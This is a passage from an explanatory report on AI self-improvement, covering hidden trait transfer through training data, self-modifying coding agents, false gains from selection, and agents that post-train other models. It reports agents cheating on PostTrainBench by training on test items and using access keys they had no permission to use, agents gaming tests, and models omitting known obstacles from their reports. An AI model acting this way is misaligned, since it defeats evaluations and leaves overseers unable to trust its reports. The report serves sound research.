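A successor can also inherit a trait that nobody can see in the data. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of those answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

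Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Traits also passed through code and written solutions to maths problems.

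The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not make it prefer owls. The effect did occur in both directions between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers report began from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small training step moves the teacher's weights by d. For an input x, its output changes by about J(x)d, where J(x) describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs moves its weights by

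s = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)d,

where η is a small positive number and the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying by d gives

d · s = η Σ ‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. If d increased the teacher's preference for owls, s has the same effect on the student or none. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its J(x) is then different. The theorem by Cloud and colleagues covers small steps like these, not the thousands of larger steps in ordinary fine-tuning.

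The effect also appeared in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match extra, meaningless outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. It still recognised more than half of the test digits, though it had seen no digits or digit labels in training. The effect disappeared when the student and teacher had different starting weights.

Later tests suggest that the effect in language models is real but fragile. In 2025 Simon Schrodi and colleagues reproduced it with Google's Gemma 3 and traced most of it to a small number of tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have produced different output. Leaving those tokens out of training largely removed the effect, and in many cases rewording the prompts did too.

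*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Its experiments use open models because OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works. If this explanation is right, full training of a successor would carry less risk. But the digit experiment did not use LoRA, so LoRA cannot fully explain the effect in every kind of network.

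### What a filter can remove

Filtering for wrong answers or harmful language does not reliably remove a hidden trait. As with Thompson's compiler, inspecting the visible material is not enough. When Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the number lists, the models could not do so reliably. Schrodi and colleagues' method can locate the important tokens, but it requires comparing teachers with different traits, so a developer must already suspect what to look for.

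Whether the models share a starting point is easier to check. A successor pre-trained from new random weights does not share one with its teacher. But DeepSeek trained R1 by fine-tuning its V3 base model on samples from another model built from that same base, so traits could pass between them. R1's Qwen and Llama students had different starting points from R1.

Developers can reduce the risk by having an unrelated model write or rephrase the training data, though that model will bring its own errors. They can also test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before using its output, and test the student separately. These tests don't require finding the trait in the data, but they can miss behaviour that appears only in situations the developers didn't test.

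## Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

A language model becomes an agent when a program calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results. The harness is everything around the model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five parts: tools, the context assembled for each call, memory, skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks), and the code that connects them.

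A harness consists of ordinary text and code, so an agent that can edit programs can edit its own harness. These edits may improve the agent's work even though the model's weights stay the same. For example, an agent whose editing tool replaces whole files can write one that replaces single lines. Since the agent also uses this tool to edit its harness, its next self-edit may go better too.

### Proof before change

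In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest version of such a system, the Gödel machine. His essay *2006* (2007), on the history and future of AI, summarises the design. The machine's software starts with axioms that describe its own hardware and code, what is known about its environment, and a formal goal, such as total future reward. A proof searcher then generates pairs of a proof and a program. When it finds a proof that rewriting the machine with the program would serve the goal better, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

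In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes to its own code is globally optimal. The machine must first prove that rewriting now is better than leaving the old software running, which would keep searching for other rewrites. The proof therefore accounts for the risk that an early rewrite hinders a better one later.

A Gödel machine's guarantee covers only rewrites that its axioms can prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may miss useful rewrites. The more basic problem is that the proofs are out of reach for real tasks, so nobody runs a Gödel machine on them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and how the model was trained, and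 a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. No one has axioms that would prove whether the tool helps, but researchers can add it and count how many tasks the agent solves.

### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program called the seed improver. Given another program and a function that scores it, the seed improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is a program too, so it can work on itself:

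Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û measures how good an improver is. STOP calculates û by running the improver on ordinary programming tasks and scoring the programs it produces. Only the improver's code can change. With GPT-4 as the model, the new improvers used strategies such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

The model sees the source code of û. When the researchers replaced this code with an English description, the model found substantial improvements less often. They also kept the seed improver's prompt short, partly to limit the cost of model calls.

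STOP compares the improver from each round with the frozen seed improver on held-out tasks. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the self-improved version did better than the seed with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Such a loop therefore seems to need a model that is already good enough to improve the code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP's improver and the programs it improves are separate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one coding agent both solves the tasks and rewrites itself. Zhang and colleagues began with an agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents, and each iteration has four steps:

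1. The search picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many children lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent examines logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

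An agent can change any of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model or the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the modifications.

The team tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems to fix in Python projects, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. To save money, each child first attempted 10 tasks and went on to another 50 or so only if it did well enough. On SWE-bench, the best agents attempted 200.

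The 80-iteration run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred what the researchers call "significant API costs". The table gives their published scores, as collected in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), and the scores of two restricted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Frozen improver: the starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
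| No archive: each agent modifies the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

With the improver frozen, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when the improver could change, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. Roughly 60% of the improvement therefore required no change to the improver. The remainder is only a rough estimate of the benefit of letting the improver change, because the 10-point difference on Polyglot is just five tasks and the improvers in the two runs soon worked on different agents. The archive of earlier agents made a bigger difference than changing the improver. The best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

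The 38% also includes some luck, because the same 50 tasks guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 tasks, which includes those 50, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. If the best agent again solved 19 of the 50, it solved about 29% of the other 175, a gain of about 14 points on new tasks, compared with 24 on the original 50.

Some improvements carried over to another benchmark or model. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. When the team switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%, so the stronger model was apparently of little use until the agent had better tools.

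Zhang and colleagues also saw the system score well without doing its assigned task. They ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change so that people could trace where a behaviour came from.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and cheaper searches

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. In October 2025, Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, presented evidence that this is not always true. Some lower-scoring agents had better descendants than some higher-scoring ones.

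The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its three children solve 5, 6 and 7. Agent B solves 9, but its three children solve 11, 12 and 13. A search guided by the agents' own scores would extend A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's descendants have solved 36 of 60 tasks and A's have solved 18 of 60.

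A new agent has no descendants, so the system has to estimate this value from limited tests. According to The Decoder, it combines tree search, random sampling that takes uncertainty into account, and flexible scheduling. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the main theorem as showing that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value for every clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The working system has only estimates, so it lacks the Gödel machine's guarantee.

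As in the Darwin version, agents can edit their own code while the model and the search rules stay fixed. The developers report better results than earlier self-modifying agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, using less computing time. On Polyglot, the system reached 30.5% after 347 CPU-hours. These comparisons show that its search is efficient, but they do not isolate the value of letting the improver change. A run with a frozen improver would begin to do that.

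A later alternative, the Mendel Gödel Machine, lets a new agent learn from more than one branch. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the system compares how agents from different branches handled the same task and uses the comparison to guide changes to the code.

Searches have also become much cheaper. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports 35.1% on Polyglot after 30 steps, starting from the Darwin version's original agent. The run took less than five hours and cost $150. But the changes were written by GPT-5 mini, a newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the search method doesn't account for all of the saving.

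### How selection produces false gains

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving any given task, and the search tests eight new versions on 60 tasks. None of the changes makes any difference, so each version solves 30 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The best of the eight will solve about 35 or 36, so the search will seem to have gained about 9 percentage points. With 600 tasks, the false gain would be about 3 points.

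If the search tests the winner again, the winner's score will probably fall. Chen and colleagues describe this effect in a system called Athanor. Its researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates, and for 19 of them, the candidate's first score was higher than the average of its later scores.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three ways a loop can accept a change that does not help. It may pick the luckiest of several candidates in one round, as in the example. It may run so many rounds that a few worthless changes pass by chance. Or its later candidates may fit the test tasks because earlier results revealed something about those tasks.

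A program can overfit a test even without random noise. Suppose a program takes a test with 60 true-or-false questions, tries changing each answer once, and keeps the change if the score rises. After 60 attempts it has a perfect score, but it has learned only the answers to those questions. Standard statistical corrections for multiple comparisons do not address this, because they assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

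Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a method that lets a loop use the same test set throughout. The proposer can use separate development data freely, but the only information it receives from the test set is which candidate, if any, the loop accepted. REUSE compares the new and old versions on the tasks where their results differ. If neither version is better, each should win about half of these tasks. REUSE accepts the new version only if it wins so many that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

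The threshold becomes stricter as the search goes on. Suppose the loop has accepted m changes before round t and tests K candidates per round. There are C(t − 1, m) ways to choose the rounds in which it accepted something, and Kᵐ ways to choose the winners. Since the proposer sees only these decisions, each possible history leads to a particular set of candidates. REUSE treats the candidates from all the histories as if someone had listed them in advance, and divides the permitted error α among them. Each comparison receives

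δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (m + 1)(m + 2) × C(t − 1, m) × Kᵐ⁺¹].

With α = 5% and eight candidates, δ is 0.16% in the first round. Part of this, say half, goes to the test and the rest to estimating the size of the gain. If the two versions differ on 18 of 60 tasks, the new one must win at least 16 of the 18, compared with 13 for an ordinary test at the 5% level. By round 10, after two accepted changes, δ is about two in a billion, and even winning all 18 would not be enough. The benchmarks that self-modifying agents have used are far too small for this guarantee.

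The team tested REUSE on a much easier problem, in which a language model adjusted a program that classifies forest land. Each of 30 runs lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round and a test set of 2,000 examples. The team set aside another 50,000 examples, which no method could use, to check whether each accepted change had really helped.

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True gain, percentage points |
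|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| In the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Permitted error divided equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE eliminated false acceptances, but its final system was no better than the one produced by taking the best score. That simpler rule accepted many useless changes along with the useful ones, yet its test set overstated the total gain by only 0.43 points. In this experiment, false gains therefore distorted the record of progress more than they harmed the final system. They could do more harm with a test set of 60 tasks instead of 2,000, or where a bad change is hard to undo.

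### A census of 114 studies

In October 2026 Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how researchers test such loops. They found 173 papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of these, 114 reported building and testing an improvement loop, and 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. The field is very young, with 106 of the 173 papers posted since the start of September.

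| Practice | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Testing the final system on tasks never used for selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparing the loop with an alternative at equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Repeating the whole loop and testing the result of at least two runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Testing intermediate versions, among studies that claim accumulating gains | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Comparing improvers from the same start at equal budget, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

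In 73% of the studies, researchers reported only one run or did not say how many they had done. A single run can take weeks, which probably explains many of the missing reruns.

The true figures for testing may be lower. An AI assistant did most of the initial coding of the studies, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30. When the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the studies in this sample that called themselves recursive, only 45% tested on tasks never used for selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. On the other hand, some researchers may have run checks that they didn't report, which the census would not count.

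In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own results show gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its agent's score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, but the same harness gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks not used in the search. The harness from the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of those benchmarks. In a robotics study, an agent kept passing tests of new skills over 123 rounds but never completed the target task. The test for reaching an object accepted any position within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

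Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 include some related comparison, and 22 of those favour the new method. But most of these comparisons do not test that claim directly. Seven studies compare a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, as Zhang and colleagues did. Nine make other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator or using a different method. Three start both improvers from the same point but do not report that the budgets were equal.

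Only STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS meet both conditions. Sivia gave its original updater and its learned updater the same skill to revise, and the learned updater did better. MASS compared how well two generations of a model improved the same workflows, and the later generation did better. But MASS used one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and while its scores from model judges rose, its results stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

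## Agents that run experiments and train other models

Self-modifying agents rewrite the code and instructions around a model whose weights stay the same. Other agents change how a model is trained. They edit a training program, start a run, measure the resulting model and decide what to try next, which is much of what researchers at AI companies do.

### Five-minute experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which gives a coding agent a program for training a small language model and leaves the agent to improve it. The agent works in cycles and keeps some of its changes, one of which is described by Garry's List.

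The agent starts with the idea that the model might learn more if training adjusted its weights more often. It edits the code to halve the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. It then trains the model for five minutes, the limit for every experiment, and measures how well the model predicts text outside the training data. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The score improves, so the agent keeps the change and starts the next experiment from the new code. Otherwise, it would have restored the old code.

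An agent can run about 12 of these experiments an hour. The table combines three sets of results that Garry's List, VentureBeat and Fortune (2026) report.

| Session | Experiments | Changes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published progress chart | 83 | 15 | Not given |
| One night | 126 | Not given | 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte |
| Two days | About 700 | About 20 | Training time on a larger model down 11% |

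The 11% reduction in training time is the most informative figure. Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a larger model and measured how long it took to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, making training 1.12 times as fast. His program was already efficient before the agent started. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, training GPT-2 took 168 hours and cost around $43,000 in 2019, while Karpathy's program did it for about $48.

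Some of the 20 changes may be useless, because an agent that keeps every new best score would accept about six of 700 worthless changes by luck. The test on a larger model guards against this, since lucky scores on the small model would not make the larger one train faster. But the test measures only the changes' combined effect, so it can't identify the useless ones. Karpathy called such gains "fragile", and some gains from one session did not reappear in the next.

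Autoresearch is a closed loop in which an agent runs experiments to improve a small model. The language model behind the agent doesn't change, and the small model is far too weak to run the experiments itself.

### Tests of training speed

Anthropic uses a similar task to track its own models, asking each one to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Its models made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

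The 52-fold speed-up can't be fairly compared with Karpathy's 1.12-fold one, because the possible speed-up depends on how slow the program is at the start. The rise from 3 to 52 is more meaningful, because later models improved the same kind of program more than earlier ones did. This is close to a swap test if the models also had the same budget. It still tests only engineering on one small program, with a clear target and quick results.

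OpenAI's test is named after NanoGPT, another of Karpathy's small training programs. Programmers compete publicly to train a small model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time, and Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) turned this contest into a standard test for agents. They argue that a benchmark should have a goal worth reaching in itself, so that a record score is also an advance in the field.

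The November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes a NanoGPT test and four others. In the other four, a model has to find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, write a fast kernel for an OpenAI chip, improve a language model by training it further, and build models for data-science competitions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result "a huge jump", but he doubts that the five tests alone give a good picture of a model's ability to do AI research.

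### PostTrainBench

Agents can work on what a model learns as well as how fast it trains. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent receives a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and must raise the model's score on one specified benchmark. The agent has 10 hours on a single H100 GPU to find or create the training data, write the code and pick the final version of the model.

The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions that the base models' developers had post-trained. An agent could still beat the developers on a narrow target. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's small Gemma 3 model to score 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software tools in the right format, and the official version scored lower. But the agent's model only had to do well on that one test, while an official model has to be good at many things.

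Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting an official model they had downloaded, or generating data with access keys they found but had no permission to use.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The average covers seven benchmarks and gives them different weights.

| Trained by | Average | Tool calling (BFCL) | Chat (ArenaHard) | Science questions (GPQA) |
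|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.52 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 4.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.48 | 46.00 | 7.95 | 33.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.77 | 47.00 | 37.19 | 27.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.48 | 93.50 | 13.57 | 30.47 |
| Alibaba (official model) | 44.81 | 84.00 | 49.20 | 33.26 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official one. It also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on six of the seven benchmarks, starting from the same base model and working in the same harness. The gain was uneven, and the largest part came from tool calling.

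The GPQA scores suggest that the agents were mostly teaching models to answer in the required format. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The base model scored below 5% because it rarely gave an answer in the required form, and even the official model is only 8 points above guessing. Learning the format could therefore account for most of the rise from 5% to about 30%.

*EvoMaster* (2026) describes a run that supports this reading, in which an agent trained a small Gemma model for GPQA. The agent read the scoring program, chose some multiple-choice data and trained a first version. That version scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it had learned to copy the instructions in the prompt and never gave an answer. The agent reformatted the training examples and trained again, and the second version scored 30.13% on the full test, with a standard error of 2.17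 points. Finding this fault is research work, but the model probably learned little science.

Researchers are now trying to improve agents' performance on the benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists systems that give agents better tools, such as a shared record of which training data has worked. RSI-Dojo goes further by generating many post-training tasks and collecting agents' attempts at them, so that a model can be trained to do post-training.

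### Six days to train an assistant

Agents in PostTrainBench know the test in advance, but people who build an assistant don't know what users will ask. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructed ten agents to train the strongest model possible, without telling them which benchmarks would measure it. From 29 September to 5 October 2026, each agent post-trained the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion weights. Each had 1,000 GPU-hours, $300 for its own model calls and up to six days.

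The team then tested the finished models on benchmarks and in a blind vote. For each of 12 benchmarks, the team calculated how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own post-trained version a model had closed, then took the median. If the base model scores 20 and NVIDIA's version scores 60, a model that scores 50 has closed 75% of the gap. The blind vote took place online and at a conference on language models. Visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and picked the better one. The ratings below adjust for length and formatting, because people tend to prefer long answers with lists and bold text. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

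| Agent | GPU-hours used | Benchmark gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
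| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| NVIDIA's version | – | 100% | 1,094 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant, and Astra's was level with NVIDIA's in the adjusted ratings. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's led 1,182 to 1,161. Each agent ran only once, and the ratings are based on 795 votes, so small differences between agents mean little.

The agents reached these results with well-known methods. All of them first trained their models on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then used public data on which of two answers people or models had preferred. Four also generated data and checked it automatically. GLM-5.3, for example, sampled answers to 14,949 maths problems and kept the correct ones, as in rejection sampling.

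The agents spent much of their time getting training to run at all. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors before writing its own training program, which was about seven times faster than the standard one. One of Kimi K3's jobs waited more than 30 hours for free GPUs. Step 5 Preview could not submit its best model because it had cancelled that model's training job, and only completed jobs counted.

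People had to intervene once, when agents were reserving so much memory that GPUs stood idle. The team capped the memory for each GPU, and one minute later Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs from one GPU with 80 GB to two GPUs with 120 GB.

The instructions did not mention safety. On a test of harmful requests, where a higher score means more useful help, the base model scored 16.9. The models that Gemini, Grok and Muse Spark trained scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. These three refused between 54% and 64% of the requests, while NVIDIA's version refused 99%.

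Astra is far more capable than the assistant it trained. Its success shows that a strong model can make a weaker one useful, mostly with data and methods that people had published. It does not show that Astra could train a better version of itself, since there would be no finished model to catch up with.

### Three more days with human feedback

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes from between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own model, along with 500 GPU-hours, $150 and three more days. Nobody told the agents what patterns the votes contained.

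Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's version in the adjusted ratings, and the median gain was 28 points. DeepSeek's model improved most, from 207 points behind to 35 behind. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, so its main fault was probably saying too little. Step's model rose by 98 points with answers about as long as before, so length does not explain every gain.

Benchmark scores hardly changed, with the median model closing another two percentage points of the gap. The models that people liked better were not the ones whose benchmark scores rose. MiniMax's model gained 68 points in people's ratings but fell 18 points on the benchmarks, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs required. Its score for harmful help also rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

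Every agent received the feedback, so some of the gain may come from three extra days of work rather than from the feedback. A control group of agents with the same time and budget but no votes would show how much.

### Longer loops and larger models

In RSI Arena the agents stayed the same from one stage to the next, but *RSI-Env* (2026) has a mode in which each accepted version of a system, including its model and its harness, becomes the improver for the next round. In one experiment, accuracy on short factual questions rose from 82.0% to 85.0% and then 88.0%. The system kept improving after it took over its own development, but without a swap test these gains don't show that the later version was a better improver.

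*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a longer loop on a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model. The system proposed changes to the training data and method, launched runs, evaluated the results and decided what to keep. It completed four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. Earlier public demonstrations had mostly used models with around 124 million weights. The paper claims to be the first public report of autonomous post-training at this scale, and deliberately does not claim to match human researchers. The same system also post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion weights. Those runs show that the process can finish at those sizes, but not how good the results are, because there are no public human results to compare them with.

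OpenAI made a similar announcement in July 2026, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, after a brief and rather vague prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training configurations, selected GPUs and ran the post-training script. This sounds more like running an existing procedure than inventing one, and Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, soon added a clarification. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of the three models in the family High for self-improvement.

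A preprint posted in September 2026 by researchers in China proposes a five-level scale for such systems. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people lead most of the development at the lower levels, and the systems take on more of it at the higher levels. The scale doesn't measure how much a system improves with each cycle. The researchers' goal is "the last AI built by humans", a system that could create its own successors.

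The computer scientist Peter Bentley objects that improvement driven by feedback is decades old. He is right about the principle, as Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s shows, but programs can now handle more of the loop. Samuel chose the board features, wrote the learning rule and decided what counted as better. The agents in RSI Arena chose their own data and wrote their own training code and tests, although people still chose the base model, the budget and the final evaluation. A feedback loop is not a breakthrough in itself, but Bentley's objection doesn't settle how far the newer loops can go.

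### Choosing experiments and knowing when to stop

Most of these tests give the agent a goal and a way of scoring its work. Open-ended research also requires deciding which question is worth asking, which experiment would answer it and whether the result is convincing.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's work on their own question. Even so, the agents' weakness here was evidently not in writing code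 or running experiments.

RSI Arena contains smaller examples of poor judgement. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, with 981 GPU-hours unused, because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test that Gemini had written. A careful researcher would have concluded that the test was too easy. The model closed only 41% of the benchmark gap. Muse Spark 1.3 trained its model to reason at length, which raised its score on a 2026 maths competition to 66.7, compared with 21.7 for NVIDIA's version with reasoning turned off. But the model often ran out of space before it answered, and people ranked it eighth of ten.

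More computing time did not make up for such choices. Across the ten agents, GPU-hours used were not clearly related to either measure of success.

Some agents showed better judgement. On each of the first two days, Astra found benchmark questions in its training data, removed them and started again from the base model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro removed more than 200,000 examples for the same reason. The rules banned training on test questions, but both agents checked for them without being told that their data contained any.

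In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax describes an arrangement in which researchers plan the experiments and decide what comes next, while its M2.7 model reads the logs, fixes bugs and adjusts the settings of training runs. M2.7 also worked alone for 100 rounds on a programming agent's harness, guided by a score, which it raised by 30% on the company's own tests.

However, people need accurate reports to make good decisions. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A researcher who isn't told that half the runs crashed may trust a result that should be checked.

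### From small models to large ones

Agents can try hundreds of ideas only because each test uses little compute. Even in RSI Arena, the average job used only about 1.3 GPU-hours. No agent can test hundreds of ideas on full-size models, so the value of its work depends on whether results from small tests also hold for large models.

A short test can favour the wrong change. In an invented example, two versions of a training program have the following errors after t minutes:

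A: 3.0 + 1/√t  B: 2.9 + 1.5/√t

After five minutes, A's error is 3.45 and B's is 3.57, so an agent with a five-minute limit would keep A. The two are equal at 25 minutes. After 100 minutes, A's error is 3.10 and B's is 3.05, and B stays ahead from then on. Autoresearch's smaller batch could also turn out worse in longer runs, since part of its advantage is that it fits more adjustments into five minutes.

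Model size matters in the same way, as it did for the learned optimiser VeLO. Karpathy's changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, a retelling of his posts. This was a modest test, and both models are tiny by current standards.

If an 11% saving carried over to the largest models, between nine and ten such savings a year would match the threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that Genewein and colleagues estimate. But the agent would probably save less in another two days on the same program, because it has already found the easy changes.

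Researchers usually bridge the difference in size by testing changes on progressively larger models. For example, an agent might try 700 changes on a tiny model, repeat the best 20 on a model ten times larger, and then test the few that still help on a model ten times larger than that. If each test takes 100 times as much compute at each step up, the 20 repeats use nearly three times as much compute as the whole first search. Choosing which changes to test at the next size therefore matters more as models grow, and agents have their weakest record on this kind of decision.

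Post-training results carry over more easily in one respect, because the experiments can use a model of useful size from the start. The 30-billion-weight model in RSI Arena is large enough for people to use as an assistant. The agents also met problems that never arise in a five-minute run on one GPU, such as full disks, long queues and jobs that the cluster stopped halfway, and most agents worked around them. Their results still provide little evidence about how agents would handle pre-training a new model from random weights, where a single mistake can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips.

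## How much AI speeds up AI development inside the companies

AI companies use agents like those in the previous section on their own training code and experiments, and several have published figures on how much this helps. Some count the code that AI writes, others ask employees how much faster they work, and a few track how quickly new models improve. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a person or organisation. Code counts are the easiest to collect, but they are a poor guide to how soon a better model will arrive.

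### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic shows that people there now write little code by hand, but not how much more they get done. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day. If Claude takes over 80 of them, its share is 80% and the total stays the same. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, its share is again 80%, but the total is five times as large. The share also doesn't measure whether the code was worth writing.

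In June 2025, when the tools were much weaker, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that more than 30% of the company's new code used AI suggestions and that engineers' overall speed had risen by about 10%.

### Code merged per person

Anthropic also counted how much code each contributor merged. Compared with 2021–2024, the amount was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what the last figure implies for research. He models research output as

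(code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

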